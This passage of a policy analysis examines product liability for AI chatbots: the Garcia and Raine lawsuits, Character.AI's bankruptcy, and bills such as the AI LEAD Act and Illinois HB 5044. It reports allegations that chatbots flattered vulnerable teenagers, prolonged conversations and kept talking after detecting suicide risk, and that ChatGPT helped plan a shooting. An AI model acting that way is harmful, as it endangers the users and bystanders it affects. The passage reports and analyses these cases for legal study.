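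Coordination partly addresses CHT's complaint that courts would produce conflicting rulings, because one judge can now decide the issue for all these plaintiffs, but it doesn't cover cases elsewhere. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a separate suit over two deaths while the state cases went ahead, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

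A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Because the victim was a bystander, CHT's framework as worded would not give his widow a clear federal claim.

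### The Center for Humane Technology's role

CHT was an expert consultant to the plaintiffs' lawyers in both *Garcia* and *Raine*. CHT says that in *Garcia* its staff explained the technology to the legal team and researched the app's design and the psychological risks of similar chatbots. They also helped shape the argument that a race to build advanced AI had produced unsafe products, and presented their analysis to policymakers, including at a conference for state attorneys general.

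CHT describes a narrower role in *Raine*. Its *Litigation Case Study* on OpenAI says CHT advised on technical matters and handled publicity for the suit's launch. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines alongside the law firm Edelson, credits CHT with "technical expertise".

CHT therefore had a stake in how people understood the *Garcia* ruling, and it overstates the ruling when it says that Conway "pierced the corporate veil" by keeping the founders in the case. Piercing the veil usually means making a company's owners pay its debts. The founders objected that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, and Garcia replied that it did because they and the company were effectively one. Keeping them as defendants at that stage did not make them liable for anything.

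CHT's work on *Garcia* also sits oddly with its own proposal, which would probably not cover a companion app like Character.AI.

### Safer designs and proof of causation

The families' petition for coordination lists the design features they consider defective: memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery that affirms whatever the user feels, prompts that prolong conversations, and constant availability. The Raine complaint also proposes a safer design. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes its allegation that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations, directed users to help, and flagged messages for human review. The complaint says the company already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

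That allegation fits CHT's design test well, because a precaution already in use is plainly feasible. The Raines' lawyers at Edelson add that, shortly before releasing GPT-4o, the model at issue, OpenAI dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. If they can prove this, OpenAI's earlier rule would serve as the alternative design. The company could still argue that a blanket refusal makes ChatGPT less useful to people who want to talk about suicidal thoughts or who have lost a relative to suicide.

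Human review would cost more. The petition cites OpenAI's figure of 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Suppose the software flagged one user in a thousand each week and a reviewer spent five minutes on each case (both figures are invented). OpenAI would need about 1,460 full-time reviewers. At $100,000 each, they would cost $146 million a year. If a court valued each death at $10 million, the reviewers would have to prevent 15 deaths a year to justify their cost, before counting the loss of privacy.

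The safeguards that would prevent the most harm are the hardest to fit into Conway's distinction between design and expression. A system that stops conversations about suicide acts on what the chatbot says, so OpenAI can describe a claim that it should have used one as an attack on expression. Limits on memory or human-like mannerisms are easier to defend as design changes, but it is harder to show that they would have saved a particular person.

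National Law Review raises a further difficulty, quoting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how little developers know about why a model chooses certain words. Because flattery emerges from training, a plaintiff may struggle to identify a specific change that would have removed it. This is much less of a problem for memory or message flagging, which engineers add deliberately.

As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, the Raines also claim that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. This older standard lets jurors rely on their own expectations without comparing the costs of different designs. CHT's framework does not include it, so families like the Raines would lose this argument if a federal law based on the framework replaced state claims.

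Causation may be harder to prove than a design defect. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death, although many now allow a claim when the suicide was foreseeable. A family must also show that a safer design would probably have prevented the death. Sewell had been diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder, and his therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, blamed social media.

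A design can fail the risk-utility test and still leave every family without a claim. The invented chatbot causes $65 million of harm a year. If a safeguard with a total burden of $10 million would prevent 30% of that harm, or $19.5 million, the design without it is defective. But a family with no evidence beyond the 30% figure could not show that the safeguard would *probably* have saved their child, so the developer would pay nothing if no family had better evidence.

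Chat logs can provide better evidence because they record what the chatbot told a particular person and how that person responded. They can support either side. OpenAI cites the 100 referrals as proof that ChatGPT tried to get Adam help, but they also suggest that the software repeatedly detected danger and let the conversations continue.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause, which makes an alternative explanation harder to find than in *Raine*. But the family blames philosophical conversations that allegedly convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. A court could easily regard those as ideas, and product liability has never offered a remedy for ideas.

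State governments can avoid much of this by suing for deception, which they can generally prove without showing that it caused a particular death or that ChatGPT is a product. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the primary charge as making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. Private plaintiffs would have no close equivalent to the states' deception claim under CHT's framework, which omits the 1979 model act's claim for untrue statements about a product.

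### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. CNN reports assets of $50 million to $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. Disney's $20 million offer sets the minimum bid for an auction. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the offer is for a permanent but non-exclusive license to the company's intellectual property, so another buyer could still take over the app. The company says it will shut down the platform if no sale goes through.

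A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. Injured people become creditors, and unless insurance covers their claims, they usually rank behind lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy. Suppose a sale raised $60 million, those higher-ranking claims took $30 million, and everyone else was owed $150 million. Each remaining creditor would receive 20 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $10 million judgment or unpaid settlement would get $2 million. The court can also let a buyer take the business free of most earlier claims.

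The halt does not normally protect other defendants, which makes Google's role important. Google argued in *Garcia* that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but Garcia alleged that the underlying model originated at Google. If so, Google might count as a developer under CHT's framework, which would give families a defendant able to pay.

The halt restricts regulators less. Governments can generally still enforce safety laws, though they cannot freely collect money. Two days after the filing, about 40 attorneys general told the court in a notice what they would expect of any buyer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), their conditions include age checks that do not rely on a birthdate the user types in, limits on minors' open-ended chats and the removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists. The states did not formally object to a sale but reserved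 the right to do so.

The case offers some evidence that liability changes behavior. After the lawsuits began, Character.AI added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and stopped under-18s from holding back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. Political pressure was growing at the same time, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause. The attorneys general point out that the restriction on minors is voluntary, that users can get around it, and that a buyer could reverse it.

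It is much weaker evidence that liability destroyed the company. Character.AI blamed high development costs, and its chief executive cited legal, regulatory and operational problems together. The company was also competing with much larger ones. The lawsuits may have contributed indirectly, since CHT describes the app's users as mostly young and the restriction on minors probably made it less appealing to them.

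Liability came late for anyone seeking compensation. Garcia alleges in her complaint that Google agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI and rehired its founders in August 2024, two months before she sued. By the time of the bankruptcy, the company's reported assets were less than 4% of that sum. If the founders expected in 2022 to be gone by 2026, the prospect of a judgment that year gave them little financial reason to be careful. Compulsory liability insurance would address that problem by making the company pay for some of the risk from the start, but only if insurers were willing to cover a product with almost no record of past claims.

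## State and federal bills that take the same approach

Since 2024, legislators and advocacy groups have drafted several bills that would apply product liability to AI. One federal bill repeats parts of CHT's wording, but none of the main bills includes the protection CHT proposed for developers who test their systems and disclose the risks.

### Evidence of the framework's influence

The Transparency Coalition's *Legislators have filed AI ‘duty of care’ liability bills in 10 states* (2025) counted 11 such bills by 12 March 2025. The coalition, which campaigns for AI liability laws, described the Center for Humane Technology's (CHT's) framework alongside the count but did not say that any of the bills came from it. CHT's own evidence of a link is also indirect. Its *Policy in Action* cites the coalition's coverage and quotes two witnesses from a 2024 Senate hearing, Helen Toner and David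 Evan Harris, who recommended liability. Neither quotation mentions the framework.

The AI LEAD Act is better evidence of CHT's influence. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025 to classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. The bill, *S. 2937* (U.S. Senate, 2025), defines a developer as someone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" the product. CHT's definition uses the same verbs in the same order. One of the bill's findings also closely follows CHT's sentence about legislative guidelines bringing "more predictable legal outcomes" and promoting business innovation. The bill's wording probably comes from CHT's text, unless both drew on an earlier document.

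CHT praised the AI LEAD Act in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* but did not claim to have helped write it. The sponsors named 12 endorsers in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The list includes the Tech Justice Law Project, CHT's partner in the chatbot lawsuits, but not CHT.

The liability rules in the AI LEAD Act have a different origin. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces them partly to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for state legislators. Much of their wording also matches the Restatements of Torts. The design defect claim requires a reasonable alternative design, as the Third Restatement of 1998 does, and a separate strict liability claim uses the language of the Second Restatement of 1965.

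Several chatbot bills derive from model legislation that CHT did not write. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) drafted the model, *People-First Chatbot Bill*, for the Consumer Federation of America, the privacy group EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. They compare chatbots to chargers that catch fire and airbags that fail to open. EPIC (2026) says that Illinois's HB 5044 comes from the model's liability section. CHT is not among the model's many endorsers, so the resemblance to its framework is weak evidence of CHT's influence.

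### How the main proposals compare

The table covers CHT's framework, the AI LEAD Act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (HB 5044, 2026) and the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a template for state legislatures published in July 2026.

| | CHT framework | AI LEAD Act | Illinois HB 5044 | Future of Life Institute template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
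| Systems covered | Dual-use foundation models and six high-risk uses | Almost any AI system | Chatbots that simulate conversation | General-purpose models capable of serious harm |
| Standard | Reasonable care | Reasonable care for design and warnings, plus a strict liability claim and a claim for broken promises | Strict liability | The state's existing product liability law, with added factors |
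| Who is liable | Developers; deployers only in government suits | Developers; deployers who modify or misuse a system, or whose developer cannot pay | Anyone who creates, distributes or offers the chatbot | Developers, distributors and deployers |
| Protection for compliant firms | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | None, though courts may consider compliance with safety law | None | None, since compliance does not by itself defeat liability |
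| Who may sue | Any person or company, and the Attorney General | Individuals, classes of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general | Harmed users | Anyone with a claim under state law |
| Effect on other law | Not stated | Overrides conflicting state law but allows stronger protections | Not stated | Adds to existing state claims |

All three alternatives could cover a companion app such as Character.AI, which CHT's framework would probably miss. The AI LEAD Act does so through a very broad definition. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), it includes software that helps make predictions or recommendations by almost any computational method, so a mortgage calculator might qualify. The Future of Life Institute's template concerns "frontier" models, but a model qualifies if it can work across two areas,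 such as language and reasoning, and could cause severe psychological harm without meaningful human control. The definition sets no minimum amount of computing power.

The AI LEAD Act also specifies which harms count, which CHT left open. PRIA's *AI LEAD Act* lists financial loss and mental distress among them, so a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent could have a claim. The Act's enforcement section lets individuals and governments sue but does not mention companies. Avianca and Nippon Life would therefore probably still have no claim, even though the Act recognizes their kind of loss.

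The Act would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the injury happened earlier. Barnes & Thornburg warns that applying the law retroactively raises questions of fairness. Doing so could compensate existing victims, but it could not make developers more careful about products they have already released.

### What compliance would be worth

The AI LEAD Act omits both the preventive duties in CHT's framework and the presumption that developers earn by meeting them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a one-page summary, explains that the bill does not prescribe steps for companies to take during development. The bill's treatment of compliance with safety laws is stricter than the 1979 model act's. A developer that met an applicable safety law could use that as evidence, but a court would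 have to treat a product that broke the law as defective with respect to the risks the law addresses.

The AI LEAD Act also lets a jury infer a defect when an injury is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Ketan Ramakrishnan wants a similar inference for flagrant malfunctions, but CHT's presumption could weaken it.

The Future of Life Institute's template would encourage testing by penalizing developers for missing records. Developers would have to keep their test results, incident reports and logs of model behavior for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case. This would make it risky for developers to avoid creating evidence, which CHT tried to discourage through compulsory disclosure.

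Suppose a chatbot injures a user even though its developer completed every recommended test and gave adequate warnings, and no feasible design would have prevented the injury. Under CHT's framework, the developer would owe nothing. Under the AI LEAD Act, the design claim would normally fail, but the user could try the strict liability claim, which applies to a product in an "unreasonably dangerous" defective condition. The Act does not define that phrase, and if courts read it broadly, plaintiffs could avoid having to propose a safer design. Under the institute's template, the outcome would depend on the state's existing test for defects, and the developer's testing would count in its favor.

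HB 5044 would probably make this developer pay, because reasonable care is no defense. The bill doesn't make clear whether the user must prove a defect. One clause treats chatbots like products in other strict liability cases, which normally require a defect, but the next makes the provider liable for "any injury" it causes a user through the chatbot. Read literally, that could include a burn a user suffers while following a sound recipe. A court might well infer a defect requirement, but the legislature could avoid the problem by adding one to the bill.

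The bills also differ on what happens when a developer runs out of money. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer can be liable in place of an insolvent developer and then seek repayment from it. If a patient won $10 million from a hospital, and the bankrupt developer's creditors received 20 cents on the dollar, the hospital would recover $2 million and lose the other $8 million. This would protect the patient better, but it would give hospitals a strong reason to buy only from the richest developers. The rule would do little for Character.AI's users because they dealt with the developer directly.

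### Where the bills stand

PRIA lists the AI LEAD Act as introduced, with no roll-call votes. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as sponsors in March 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

HB 5044 returned to the Illinois House Rules Committee on 27 March 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026), and was still there at the end of April. Witnesses testified about it in early May. In Maryland, the People-First model's three authors all supported HB 1250, a similar chatbot bill, at a hearing on 3 March. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists technology, retail and film groups and two insurance associations among the opponents. Insurers may have objected as chatbot users rather than as underwriters, but their opposition suggests that they may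 not welcome AI liability.

New Jersey's A5607 has advanced further. An Assembly committee approved it on 19 October 2026, two weeks after its introduction, and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, according to The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. Supporters say the bill also follows the People-First model. The Future of Life Institute's text is a template that a legislator would have to introduce. Its second template, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would impose strict liability for catastrophes.

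### The case against AI-specific liability

NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, told Illinois legislators that AI systems change through updates and respond differently to each user, whereas products such as brake pads and medicines stay the same after manufacture and fail in foreseeable ways. It argued that because no developer can predict every failure, strict liability would make companies pay for harm they could not control.

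Medicine is a poor example for this argument because some side effects are discovered late. Updates also give an AI developer more control over its product than a carmaker has over brake pads it has already sold. CHT's test would not require a developer to foresee the exact words of a harmful answer. After *Garcia* and *Raine*, a chatbot company would find it hard to call encouragement of self-harm an unforeseeable *kind* of failure. The Future of Life Institute's template would go further by barring developers from arguing that a model acted unexpectedly. It would also treat a model's harmful outputs as part of the product, which invites the free speech defense that Character.AI used in *Garcia*.

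NetChoice is more persuasive about the drafting of HB 5044. The bill's definition of a chatbot could include search results or spoken driving directions, and the bill doesn't say what happens when a user ignores a warning. NetChoice also accepts liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care in "design, testing and disclosure", which is close to CHT's standard, so the two groups still disagree mostly about whether Illinois negligence law is already adequate. OpenAI says it had no duty to warn about the Florida State University gunman, which suggests that developers will contest negligence claims too.

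In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Daniel Lyons (2025) objects to any special rules for AI. He argues that a job candidate rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased manager or a bad algorithm, and that extra liability for using AI would discourage employers from adopting tools that might be fairer than people and easier to audit. He prefers Utah's approach, which applies ordinary consumer protection law and does not let companies escape liability by blaming AI.

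Lyons mainly criticizes Colorado's AI Act and a New York City hiring law, which regulate the businesses that use AI. This criticism applies less to CHT's framework, which mainly concerns developers. Treating AI as a product would also bring it under the general law that already covers toasters and cars. Lyons concedes that if AI exposes a gap in legal protection, the law is at fault. CHT could reasonably argue that excluding software from product liability is such a gap.

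The objection is stronger against CHT's preventive duties. Lyons complains that Colorado's law makes companies take costly steps to earn "only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care", the same reward CHT offers. Such costs fall hardest on small firms, which CHT exempts only when they are deployers. In a hypothetical case where compliance costs $2 million a year, a developer earning $10 billion would spend 0.02% of its revenue on it, while one earning $10 million would spend 20%. CHT replies that legal uncertainty already favors the largest companies, but a small company could still find a clearer rule too expensive to follow.

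### The patchwork complaint and federal preemption

Opponents of state AI laws also argue that companies cannot follow 50 different sets of rules. In 2025, 38 states enacted about 100 AI measures (Leake & Andersson). Senator Ted Cruz cited this patchwork that September when he renewed his call for a federal moratorium on state AI laws (Lyons).

CHT also objects to variation among states, arguing in its framework that liability standards "differ from state to state" and so make fault unpredictable for injured people. It proposes a federal liability statute, which is a sensible reply to a demand for uniformity but only works if Congress acts. Meanwhile, it encourages policymakers across the country to adopt its approach, which could produce more variation. A company could often build one product for the strictest state, as manufacturers of physical goods do. Illinois might then set the standard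 for products sold in Texas, so the dispute is partly about which legislature should decide.

Federal preemption could help CHT's approach or defeat it. The AI LEAD Act would create a national minimum and let states impose stronger protections, so HB 5044 would probably survive. Companies would still face different rules in different states, but every victim would have at least one federal claim. A statute that removed state claims without giving victims a federal right to sue would leave them worse off than they are now.

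In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* warned that the moratorium would also block lawsuits by people whom AI had injured or defrauded. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy. The order did not address product liability, as Leake & Andersson points out, and a president cannot override state law by order alone.

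The draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, released on 18 March 2026, would impose a federal duty of care on chatbot developers and require yearly outside audits of high-risk systems. The Fulcrum reports that it would also override most state AI laws. The draft would advance CHT's approach only if families could enforce the new duty in court or keep their existing state claims. It has not become law, and members of Congress have since proposed other ways to combine federal rules with preemption of state laws.

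Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* adds that the bill would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Ordinary product liability law might fall outside that wording because it applies to every industry. A statute that singled out frontier models, like the Future of Life Institute's template, would be much more likely to be preempted. A state that passed a law declaring AI a product to help victims could therefore have a rule that is easier to preempt than that of a state whose courts reached the same result under general law.

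By September, Senate majority leader John Thune was negotiating another bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text. The power to block a release would fill a gap in CHT's framework. But a duty limited to catastrophes would not help the parents of a teenager who died by suicide, and the override might remove the state claims they rely on.

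Trahan returned to liability on 7 October with the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* calls it draft legislation. Depending on its final wording, it could protect bystanders, whom CHT's duty clause may not cover. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections and are preparing bills on testing and company liability (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*). They take control in January, but Trump could still veto a liability bill.

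### The Center for Humane Technology's 2026 Roadmap

The Center for Humane Technology's position has broadened since its 2024 framework, which mentioned only a duty to consumers. *The AI Roadmap*, which it released in 2026, sets out seven principles, the second of which is that AI companies owe a duty of care to the public. The duty is stronger for technologies that shape people's lives more widely, which would include a popular companion app. In another principle, the Roadmap criticizes chatbots that imitate intimacy to keep people talking, the kind of design at issue in *Garcia*.

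The Roadmap also responds to arguments that companies have made since the framework appeared. It rejects both the claim that chatbot output is protected speech and the idea of legal personhood for AI. CHT now calls for independent oversight of testing, whereas the framework let developers test their own systems.

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) describes its 2024 proposal as "light-touch" in *Areas of Work*. In its summary of the Roadmap, CHT demands "clear and meaningful consequences" for harmful products and does not mention legal protection for developers who comply. That brings CHT closer to the AI LEAD Act, which it praised without objecting that the bill lacks the presumption. But the summary does not specify whether the standard should be reasonable care or strict liability, so it is unclear whether CHT would now support a bill as strict as HB 5044.
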